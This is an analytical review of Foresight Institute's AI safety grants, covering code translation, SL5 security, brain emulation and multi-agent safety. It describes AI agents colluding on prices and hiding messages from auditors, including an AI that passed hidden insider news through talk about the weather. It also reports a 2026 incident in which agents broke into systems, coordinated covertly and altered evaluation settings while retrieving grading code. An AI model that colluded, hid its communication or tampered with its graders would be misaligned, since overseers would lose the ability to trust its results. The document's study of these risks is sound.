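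AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with human oversight, according to daily.dev's summary of an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. That limit has probably risen since. According to the same summary, the project still had to raise the $100 million. Governments are funding the underlying research too. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reported that DARPA's *TRACTOR* program aims to automate translation from C to Rust at the quality of a skilled programmer, and that it gave one team of four universities $5 million.

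Foresight's donation page lists Bradley's project as a recent grant. That page is the only evidence that Foresight funded the project, and it gives no amount or results.

### Security Level 5

Lisa Thiergart's project is about protecting AI models from theft and sabotage by governments. RAND, a research organization, introduced a scale of security levels for AI in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), as protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable hacking organizations.

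No AI company has reached SL5, and AI may automate much of AI research before any does, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute hosted the task force, which Thiergart led with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. They aimed to do enough preparation that an American company could put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to, rather than to make companies adopt it immediately.

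This is why their first standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, adds 43 requirements to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, with an unusual focus on buildings, hardware and staff. A company can change its software in weeks, but it can't easily move the walls of a finished data center or replace the chips, so it has to make those decisions years ahead.

The task force had around 40 people in May 2025, according to Thiergart's conference talk *Security* (2025). More than 100 specialists have since contributed, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Thiergart now runs SL5 as a company building mock data centers in coordination with AI labs. These are real products, but the project will succeed only if a large AI company builds to the standard.

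The link to Foresight is clearer here because Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes the same project and dates the grant to 2026. Foresight's credit is limited, though, because it joined an effort that was already well under way. The task force was at work by early 2025, and the first version of the standard appeared in March 2026.

A model secured this well also stays under the control of the company that built it, which conflicts a little with Foresight's dislike of concentrated power. But SL5 still seems better if the alternative is that the most capable spy agency gets a copy.

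### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Song thinks attackers have the advantage. *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025) points out that an attacker needs only one working flaw while defenders have to repair them all, and that hospitals take 471 days on average to install a fix. AI has also become better at attacks very quickly. According to The Decoder, the length of the hacking tasks that AI could reliably complete in British government tests was doubling about every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview, which beat that trend.

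The best evidence for defenders came after Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, and up to $100 million in credits, to search their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase is mostly good news, since a company has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

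Epoch AI warned that the surge may be due as much to the extra spending as to a better model. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and even some small open models, which attackers can download, could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. That makes slow repairs more dangerous, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the old flaw.

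A small result from curl, a widely used data transfer library, is more encouraging. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one new vulnerability, of low severity. A program has a limited number of flaws, and curl's maintainers may be running out of those that current AI can find. However, few projects get nearly that much attention.

So far AI seems to help defenders who look for flaws first and fix them quickly, but otherwise it seems to help attackers. This supports Foresight's interest in security by design, since finding flaws already attracts a lot of money. It supports the Great Refactor less, because a hospital that takes more than a year to install a fix is unlikely to install a rewritten library any sooner.

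### Can a small grant matter?

Foresight's grants are tiny next to these sums, and other funders of AI safety also give much more per project. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, recommended $2.9 million for a Stanford benchmark of AI hacking skills and $2.1 million for one at New York University. The AI Safety Fund gave 11 projects a total of more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average was at least $450,000 per project, about ten times the average of Foresight's first ten grants.

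A small grant can nevertheless pay for a benchmark. Wang and colleagues limited most of their runs to about $2 per task, so testing one model on all 1,507 tasks cost about $3,000. All the experiments in the later version cost a little over $40,000 in model fees, which a typical Foresight grant would cover. Salaries cost more. A laboratory as well known as Song's could probably have found the money elsewhere, so Foresight may only have made the work happen sooner or on a larger scale.

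The Great Refactor is a much worse fit for a $100,000 grant, which at a dollar a line would translate about a sixth of a typical project in Song's newer benchmark. The grant could still pay for a convincing demonstration, or for the months of work needed to raise the other $99.9 million, but its value depends almost entirely on whether the rest is raised.

Foresight may have helped SL5 more through its fellowship than through its grant. The institute says the fellowship had earlier helped Thiergart get a US visa.

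## Why fund brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces as AI safety?

The aim of the Foresight Institute's neurotechnology grants is a powerful software mind that has human values because it is a copy of a human mind. Foresight suggested in its request on Manifund that an emulation might be aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". The science part of its autumn 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, presents emulation as "a promising alternative to misaligned AI".

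The argument needs four things to be true:

- An accurate emulation of a person has roughly that person's values, so nobody has to write those values down or train them in.
- Researchers can study the emulation and correct it more easily than an AI they trained from scratch.
- It is capable enough to work with AGI or compete against it.
- It arrives early enough to matter.

Timing is the weakest point in the case for this funding, and the point about values is the most attractive, because AI developers still can't be sure what values a model has learned in training.

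### Four routes

Foresight has backed four different kinds of work, and the argument fits only full emulation well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

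By this definition, a lo-fi emulation is a simulation. Researchers record an animal's behaviour, usually with some of its brain activity, and train a model to predict what the animal will do. On Manifund, Foresight suggested using lifetime video and no brain data. The Foresight Institute says one of its grants funded a "Turing test" for such copies, which presumably checks whether a judge can tell the model's behaviour from the animal's. Lo-fi emulation is much cheaper than copying a brain, and in its 2025 *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, the Foresight Institute preferred it to "costly long-term research". But it removes the main reason to expect an emulation to have human values. A model that has learned to act like a kind person in ordinary situations may act differently in one that nobody recorded. People already have this worry about language models, which also learn from human behaviour.

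Work on zebrafish larvae shows how hard such prediction is. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model that Immer and colleagues trained on about 1.4 hours of recordings from one fish, covering some 70,000 neurons and eight tasks. On a ninth task that was not in its training data, the model predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help.

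Brain-computer interfaces leave the person in charge and give them a faster connection to the machine. An operator might stop a dangerous action sooner, or the AI might detect from brain signals that the operator is confused. Foresight funded a review of whether such interfaces could help if AGI comes within five years. But an interface speeds up communication much more than thought, and someone supervising a thousand fast AI agents would still have to understand what they were doing. An interface could also let the AI control the person. Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department reports that researchers had an AI agent learn to control a worm's nervous system with light. This is useful science, but a person overseeing an AI would not want it to control them that way.

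The remaining route uses neuroscience to improve ordinary AI. Developers could train a model so that its internal activity resembles human brain scans, or examine it with methods that neuroscientists use to trace circuits. Foresight also funded research on "self-other overlap", the extent to which a model represents itself and others in similar ways. To deceive someone, a model has to represent their beliefs separately from its own information, so the researchers hoped that more overlap would reduce deception. A good assistant also has to represent what its user doesn't know, so too much overlap could make it less helpful. Brain data alone can't give a model good values, since people's brains are also active when they lie.

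This last kind of work suits short timelines best, because researchers can try it on existing models within months. Yet in its autumn 2026 call, Foresight asks for full and lo-fi emulation and has no separate heading for this work or for interfaces.

### How to build an emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers first preserve it with chemicals. In the standard method, they cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Researchers then have to work out what each neuron does with its inputs, partly from recordings of living animals. Finally, they run the model in a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the real animal's.

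The table shows how far this had come by late 2025, mostly from figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | complete, from several worms | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands |
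| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | tiny areas, in patients |

Scientists can map the wiring of larger brains because preserved tissue can be imaged over many years. Recording activity in living brains is harder to scale because light reaches only about 750 micrometres into tissue, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. Whole-brain recording therefore works only in very small animals. For mice and people, scientists will have to infer most of what neurons do from their structure.

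Mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the expense has been human checking. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. The newest AI tracing software has cut important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more, so checking now costs about as much as taking the images, at least for pieces of about a cubic millimetre.

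Foresight has also funded Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a group that wants to map whole mammalian brains and was hiring for work on barcoding in 2025, according to a Foresight newsletter. A barcode is a distinctive molecular label along the length of a neuron. If tracing software loses a neuron at a damaged spot, it can search for the same label on the other side. Researchers can combine barcoding with expansion microscopy, in which they swell the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report that matching barcodes across gaps has worked in a proof of concept. Foresight's grantee list gives neither the size nor the purpose of Payne's grant, so it is unclear how much the grant contributed to this result.

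Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. One team has run 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, about 120 times slower than real time. A model that Philip Shiu built from the fly's wiring diagram is more informative. When Shiu activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted activity in the neurons that extend the proboscis, as in a real fly. But the model makes strong assumptions about how each neuron behaves, and Asterisk does not count it as a simulation of the whole brain.

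The *State of Brain Emulation Report* is the clearest result of Foresight's neurotechnology grants. Max Schons led the project, which began in November 2024. His company, MxSchons GmbH, lists itself, Fieldcrest Ventures and Foresight as the funders. Foresight lists Schons and Isaak Freeman, another of the report's five authors, as neurotechnology grantees. They and their colleagues want more money for the field, so some caution about their optimism is sensible. However, they published their data, and even a detailed case against funding emulation, discussed below, relied mainly on their work.

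### The worm project

Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still can't simulate the worm. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on the problem at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if it were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, has a virtual worm that crawls but can't yet learn or follow a smell. BAAIWorm, from 2024, can zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it models only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons.

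The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong or fast each connection is, or how these properties change as the worm learns. Researchers can't infer them from behaviour, because many different combinations produce the same behaviour. The wiring also varies, with 40–50% of synaptic connections potentially differing between two worms of the same age and sex.

Some signals also bypass the wiring, because neurons release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Their measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did. This is strong evidence that a wiring map isn't enough, and it comes from the one animal whose map has been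 available for decades.

Ed Boyden of MIT and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania want to measure what every neuron does. With 26 colleagues, they set out a plan in August 2023, the month Foresight's grants began. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, treat each neuron as a function:

activity of neuron *i* now = *fᵢ*(recent activity of *i* and of every cell that influences it)

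This is the neuron's input-output function. It covers chemical signals as well as synapses, but leaves out the molecular machinery that produces the output. If researchers knew all 302 functions, they could simulate the worm by connecting them to each other and to a simulated body. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, a later version of the paper, compares this to how engineers simulate a computer chip from the known behaviour of its transistors.

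Watching the neurons is not enough to find these functions, because when two neurons are active together, one may drive the other or a third may drive both. In *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, a talk for Foresight, Kording therefore proposes switching some neurons on and observing how the rest respond.

One version of the plan starts with worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light. Each worm has two such neurons on average, and the 13% or so that have none serve as controls. Tiny channels carry ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. A flash of light activates the sensitive neurons, and a calcium sensor, scanned about ten times per second, shows which others become active. Each type of neuron has its own colour code, so the researchers can recognize it in every worm and pool the results. They then use machine learning to fit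 the functions.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that they need to record 90,000 worms for ten seconds each, roughly one worm for every pair of neurons. That is 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours (the paper mistakenly says 250 days). Handling the worms takes much longer than recording them, but one setup could process about 50,000 a year, so two could finish in a year. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated the functions are.

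Kording would call the simulation successful if it described all the worm's neural activity, all its behaviour and the effect of any stimulation. This is a demanding test, and a good one, because a model that only reproduced the worm's crawling would fail it.

Nobody can repeat the experiment on a person. A neuron in the human cortex has around 10,000 inputs, far too many to test in combination. Boyden and Kording propose an alternative in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. After testing a living worm, they would map the same animal's molecules and wiring, and learn to predict what a neuron does from that map. Scientists could then apply those rules to larger brains that they can map but not record. The main doubt about the project's value for human emulation is whether the rules would carry over. Most worm neurons don't fire the brief electrical spikes that human neurons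 use, and worms depend unusually heavily on signals outside the wiring.

Foresight describes its grant as seed funding for a much larger effort. This may be the $100,000 it gave the University of Pennsylvania in 2024, though Eva Dyer, another grantee, also works there. In *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Kording proposed a dedicated research organization because the job is too big for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no such organization existed for the worm in late 2025. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, puts the cost of a complete worm project in the range of $10 million or more, about a hundred times the Pennsylvania grant.

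### Would it arrive in time?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Others expect a longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

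Emulation is slower. The summary of the brain emulation report suggests that emulations of insects and small fish could come within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. It puts a serious attempt at the human brain about a decade or more away, at a cost of over $10 billion. Even a fly emulation will come too late if the AI Futures Project is right about when AGI will arrive. If Erdil is right, work on the human brain might be well under way by then, but probably not finished.

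A cheaper way to trace neurons or a good set of worm data could meet Foresight's requirement of milestones within one to three years, but the safety argument needs a working human emulation. The requirement covers whether a project will make progress before AGI, but not whether that progress will be useful by then. In 2026 Foresight moved emulation to the science part of its call, next to nanotechnology and longevity, where it fits better because a good brain model would help medicine whenever it arrived.

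The best reply is that AI will speed up the mapping too. Tracing used to need many human checkers, and AI may soon do nearly all of it. But some steps would remain slow even if superintelligent AI took over the work, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Preparing the tissue with chemicals would still take weeks, neurons for experiments would still take months to mature, and a careful team would test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. The essay estimates that the work would take about six months if everything went right, but more likely over a year, and would need about $10 billion of equipment.

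Running an emulation would also be expensive. The essay estimates that one would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips, at $40,000 an hour, and would think at one to five times human speed. An hour's worth of human work would then cost $8,000 to $40,000, against about $200 for a skilled human. These figures are rough, and the author worked out some of them with an AI model's help, but they would have to be too high by a factor of at least 40 before emulations could compete with skilled humans, let alone with AGI.

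Emulations might still matter if governments stopped AI development for a while and used the time to build them. Suppose the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and building an emulation takes *T* months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the agreement would have collapsed in exactly that gap, which has a probability of about

*h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*)

This chance is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). The essay supposes that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, which makes the chance at most 0.9%. It uses an estimate of 0.3%. It also gives a 1% chance that such an agreement exists and that emulations are useful, and assumes that having them in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million.

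These inputs are disputable, and the 1% is little more than a guess. But the calculation is more favorable to Foresight than it first appears. The essay assumes that the first $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million would, so small early grants are five times as effective per dollar. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, and Foresight's neurotechnology grants are well below that.

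### Would a copied person be safe?

Human values include those of tyrants and swindlers, and even a decent person might change after waking up as software with the power to copy themselves. Defenders of emulation can reply that a team would choose the person carefully, and could pause the emulation, restart it from the same state and test it in thousands of situations, which is impossible with a human leader. But developers can also pause, restart and test an ordinary AI model, so these controls give emulation no special advantage.

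Small errors in the copy could also be dangerous. Most emulations so far have fixed connections and can't learn. A useful one would need the right rules for how synapses change over hours and days, and scientists know much less about these rules than about how neurons fire. Sleep loss, antidepressants and small genetic differences all affect learning or mood in people. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might pass a short test but then drift, and after a month no longer be the person the team had chosen.

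An emulation would also probably be no easier to understand than other AI. Researchers could read the state of every simulated neuron, but they can already read every number in a language model and still struggle to understand it. They have had a complete diagram of the worm's 302 neurons for forty years and cannot predict its behavior.

### Could the research make things worse?

Neuroscience might help companies build more capable AI. Haspel and colleagues see this as a benefit, and hope the worm will inspire AI systems orders of magnitude more efficient. For a safety funder it is a drawback, since it could bring AGI closer. The effect is probably tiny. The LessWrong essay estimates that $100 million for emulation would speed up AI by about a day, so a $100,000 grant would proportionally speed it up by about a minute and a half. A complete success with the worm could matter more, but AI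 companies have advanced very quickly with little help from neuroscience, so this objection seems weaker than the one about timing.

The moral problems are more serious. With current methods, the scan destroys the brain, so the first volunteer would have to die, or already be dead. If the emulation is conscious, testing it in thousands of situations means experimenting on a person thousands of times, and deleting a faulty version may be killing someone. Training a smaller model on the emulation's behaviour, to make a copy that needs less computing power, could require running the emulation through years of experience. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their report. Foresight says in its 2026 call that emulation may help explain sentience, but none of its example projects is about how to treat an emulation.

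Better methods won't remove this problem. An emulation is supposed to be safe because it is like a person, but the more it is like a person, the less right anyone has to own it, test it or switch it off. A lo-fi model may avoid the problem if it isn't conscious, but then there is also less reason to trust its values.

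## What has it funded to keep a world of many AIs safe?

Foresight's multi-agent grants are based on the assumption that there will be many AIs with all sorts of goals, which is less hopeful than the assumption behind its neurotechnology grants. They fund research on rules that would keep people safe among those AIs.

The thinking behind these grants is in *Gaming the Future*, a short Foresight Institute book that Miller, Peterson and Duettmann worked on from 2020. Duettmann (2024) offered an updated online version as background to the AI grants. The book extends the three writers' 2017 case against putting one authority in charge. The book argues that people have never agreed on what is good, and AIs may have even stranger goals, so it is risky to build one powerful system around one set of values. But people usually accept a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a world that runs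 on voluntary deals should tend to make some people better off and nobody worse off. Property, contracts and courts have made more of these deals possible over the centuries, and the book proposes extending such institutions to AIs.

Its main model is the US Constitution, which gave separate bodies limited powers and conflicting interests so that none could rule alone. Many AIs would check each other in the same way, and secure computers would stop any of them from taking things without permission.

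The weak step is from "both sides agreed" to "nobody is worse off", because two parties can agree to something that harms a third.

### A small game of collusion

Suppose a hospital buys 100 boxes of gloves a month from two AI sales agents, A and B. Each box costs the seller $4, and each agent bids either $8 or $10 a box. The lower bidder gets the whole order, and the agents split it if their bids are equal. The table lists A's monthly profit first, then B's.

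| | B bids $8 | B bids $10 |
|---|---|---|
| A bids $8 | $200, $200 | $400, $0 |
| A bids $10 | $0, $400 | $300, $300 |

A earns more by bidding $8 whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both bid $8 and the hospital pays $800. The appeal of checks and balances is that this works even if neither agent cares about the hospital.

Now let the agents make a promise that neither can break. They both bid $10, each earns $300 instead of $200, and the hospital pays $1,000. Even without a binding promise, they can get the same result if they expect to meet again. Suppose there is a probability δ of another month after each one, and each agent will bid $8 forever if the other ever undercuts it. Undercutting brings $400 once and $200 a month from then on, so the deal holds if

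300/(1 − δ) ≥ 400 + 200δ/(1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least one half.

The hospital could hire an auditor who catches a deal with probability *p* and fines each agent *F* dollars. Colluding is worth 300 − *pF*, against 200 for honest competition, so honest competition is worth more once *pF* exceeds 100. With a $500 fine, the auditor has to catch more than one deal in five. Random checks are best, because the agents can't plan around them. Los Angeles International Airport has used a game-theory model of this kind, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025).

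The hospital could also change the payoffs by offering a bounty. Suppose it pays $150 to an agent that proves there was a deal, then splits the order between the two agents at $8 a box. The informer makes $350 instead of $300, and the hospital spends $950 instead of $1,000. But agents that can also bind themselves not to inform will still keep quiet, because together they make $600 by colluding and only $550 if one informs.

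A lot therefore depends on how well AIs can make promises to each other, and Foresight wants them to do this very well. Duettmann's 2025 post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research by Andrew Critch and others on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Such programs could reach honest agreements that people can't, because people can never be sure what the other side will do. They could also agree to fix prices. Foresight warns in its autumn 2026 call for projects that systems that make cooperation easier can make collusion easier too.

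Auditing also gets harder if the agents can hide their messages. The 2024 edition of the book describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about the shares, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the hint, but a second AI inferred the news from it and changed its investment advice. If hidden messages like this cut the hospital's chance of catching a deal to 1%, the fine has to exceed $10,000.

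Eric Drexler, Foresight's co-founder, has suggested ways to make collusion harder from the start. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a mostly critical reply to the book, lists them. Developers would use several different AIs that compete to propose answers, and other AIs to criticize the proposals, since one honest critic can expose a deal. Each AI would get only the information its task requires and would keep no memory of earlier tasks. In the glove game, an agent without memory can't punish last month's undercutting, so the agents can't sustain their deal. According to the post, the drawbacks of these measures are manageable, but ordinary developers probably won't accept them unless they already worry about collusion. The post estimates a 50% chance that the approach would give people enough time to find something more stable.

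### What the grants paid for

Most of the multi-agent grants have gone to simulations, tests and exercises, and few have led to published findings. The Foresight Institute describes one project as a computer model that simulates AI scenarios with many participants so researchers can test policies. Another uses active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to make its observations match its expectations. The grantees wanted to model agents that reason imperfectly and learn how to make them more willing to cooperate without taking power away from others. Neither project's description reports results.

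Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas built a set of tests for groups of AI agents. Most AI agents maximize one score, but these tests are based on the way living things have to balance several needs. An animal that needs both food and water gains nothing from food beyond what it can use, so it has less reason to grab everything. Foresight reported that the pair's learning method did significantly better than industry standards on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks apparently came from the pair's own framework, so the result is promising but a fairly weak test of the method.

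Another grant funded work to measure whether AI agents can collude through hidden messages or manipulate each other while an overseer tries to catch them. It also covered tests of how models exploit the other side in a negotiation. Of all the funded projects, this one seems closest to what the theory needs, since nobody can set a sensible fine without some idea of *p*. The Foresight Institute gives no results for this project either.

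Keenan Pepper, then a software engineer at Salesforce, proposed in *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research* to use simple games to study "embedded" agents, whose thinking machinery is part of the world they act in. Such an agent may be able to change itself, and others may be able to read or change it. A chess program isn't embedded in this sense, because its code is outside the game and no move on the board can erase its memory. Pepper wanted to study embedded agents before a very capable AI is in that position. In some of the games, an agent would succeed only if it revealed its internal state to its opponents, which might also teach researchers how to read such states. Foresight promised a preliminary report on these "playgrounds", but its description of the grant includes no findings.

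Foresight also paid for software to run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, for decision-makers in government and industry. The software is a web application that automates some of the work of the game's facilitators, who had more requests than they could handle. A small group called Modeling Cooperation made it. The group receives its money through the nonprofit Convergence Analysis, so Foresight's 2024 payment to Convergence may be this grant. Modeling Cooperation's *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance* reports that the group received a total of more than $400,000 in grants over six years from Foresight and two other funders.

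Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) studied the game in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, although nothing shows that Foresight paid for the study. They drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years, and found that races between AI developers were destabilizing, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and countries were hard to reconcile. These findings are believable, but the games are more useful for training than as evidence. The players may have behaved this way because the rules made races dangerous, and the rules came from researchers who already thought they were.

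### Safe agents in an unsafe system

The most substantial publication is a 2025 review of multi-agent security led by Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, which the Foresight Institute announced as a grantee's work in a newsletter that year. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, one assistant might be able to read a company's private files but not send anything, while another can send email but not read the files. Each passes its own safety test, but if the first can leave a note for the second, together they can send the files outside the company.

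The review warns that watching every message may not solve this, since agents can hide their coordination in exchanges that look exactly like harmless ones. In the glove game, *p* would then be close to zero, and no realistic fine would help. The researchers found relevant work in cryptography, game theory, network science and several other fields, but each covers only a fragment of the problem. Cryptographers, for instance, have long known how to protect a system when some of its members are traitors, but they assume strict message formats, and AI agents talk in ordinary language. The review sorts the possible threats, lists open problems and proposes a governance framework. It deliberately includes attacks rarely seen in practice so far, so it is a better guide to what to study than to how likely each danger is.

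A large case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its August 2026 "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 "AI #195", five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This is close to the problem Pepper wanted to study in toy games, because the agents had reached the system that was grading them.

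All these agents worked for one company, so the incident is not a fair test of the world of many AIs that Foresight envisions. It still counts against the idea that having many agents is enough to keep them in check. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but the attack went ahead. Agents will only check each other if they have a reason to oppose each other, and these seem to have had much the same goals.

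### The autumn 2026 call

One of the three parts of the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* grant call covers "coordination and accountability". Under "decentralized alignment", Foresight asks for ways to keep highly capable AIs in line without a central authority, such as agents that monitor each other and proofs that an agent did what it was supposed to. It also asks for tools that help large groups of people and AIs make decisions together, which is the subject of its Supercooperation workshops.

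The call suggests building such systems on Critch's idea of boundaries, which include a cell's membrane, a person's skin and private life, and a country's border. Agents with very different goals may never agree on what the world should look like, but they might agree to leave each other's boundaries alone. Critch treats boundaries as Schelling points, which are solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station. If everyone respects boundaries, each party has something safe to fall back on if a negotiation fails, so it risks less by cooperating.

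Foresight had already supported a workshop on this. Lakin's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* lists 13 participants, including Critch, Duettmann, Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple, who had once tried to simulate the worm. According to Lakin, Dalrymple's plan is to find the important boundaries in the world, especially those around people, and then protect them. This would achieve much, but not all, of what people mean by AI safety.

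Boundaries are obvious mainly in easy cases. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* asks whether the waste heat from an AI's computers counts as an involuntary interaction with the people who have to live with it. The heat from one data center hardly matters, but enough data centers could make the Earth too hot for biological life. Persuasion is also hard to classify, because an AI that talks someone out of their savings has crossed no physical boundary and the victim agreed to every step.

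Under "human empowerment", Foresight asks for rules about when people should stay in control. It suggests three cases: when human control leads to better results, when it matters for its own sake, as with responsibility or self-government, and when people couldn't take it back later. In other cases, insisting on control may waste the benefits of AI or produce "oversight theatre". For example, a doctor who has to approve 600 AI prescriptions in a ten-hour day has one minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them unread, yet the hospital can say that a human checked everything. Foresight wants tools that detect and repair such oversight.

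### Insurance for disasters nobody can pay for

The call's other proposal is AI insurance. Foresight is unhappy with AI companies that decide for themselves what to report, and with governments that intervene suddenly and without explanation. Insurers might provide a third source of judgment. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it will want to inspect an AI developer's security, look into past incidents and charge careless developers more.

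This works only for losses an insurer can pay. Suppose an AI developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, an average cost to the world of $10 billion a year. An insurer with $50 billion can't lose more than that, so a fair price for its policy is only $50 million a year, or 0.5% of the average cost. The developer then has little financial reason to reduce the risk further. Insurance also can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

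The Foresight Institute admits this is the hard part and asks for work on several possible remedies. Developers could insure each other through a jointly owned fund, which would give them a reason to watch their competitors' safety. They could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Either would raise the limit, but not to $10 trillion.

Making developers liable for near-misses looks more promising, because the developer would still exist to pay and a court would still exist to enforce payment. If the developer in the example had one serious near-miss a year on average, a charge of $10 billion for each would match the expected harm. But few companies could pay that, and any company facing such a charge would try hard to hide its near-misses. The method therefore needs outside investigators and compulsory reporting, and the call also covers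 work on reporting and investigation. Even without a remedy for the worst case, insurance could reduce ordinary AI accidents, and the inspections might also catch some larger dangers.

### Is one controller safer than many?

Many people who worry about AI would prefer one well-supervised project to a crowd of competitors. Duettmann takes this view seriously, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists its main arguments. One is that advanced AI could help a great many people build biological weapons or attack critical computer systems. If 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so within the year is

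1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Against such odds, a single controller with a 5% chance of going badly wrong looks attractive.

Foresight's answer is to make attacks harder. If better defences cut each group's chance to a hundredth of what it was, the total falls to about 1%. This is at least imaginable for computers, but nobody can make eight billion people's immune systems secure by next year. The book also relies on physical defence, with many parties watching each other for dangerous weapons. Its last chapter, *Iterate the Game*, concedes that this departs from the book's picture of an order nobody designed, because keeping interactions voluntary requires a physical enforcement mechanism. A system able to stop every dangerous laboratory would also be powerful enough to be worth capturing. Spreading control of it among many parties makes capture harder but may also make the system slower to act.

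The next worry is competition, because each developer may cut safety work if it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Duettmann's post suggests that personal AIs could help people escape such traps by finding partners, negotiating and checking that everyone keeps their word. This could help a lot, but only if the AIs were trustworthy before the race ended. The post also points out that aiming for one controller doesn't avoid a race. A country that believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to gain permanent control of the world has a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

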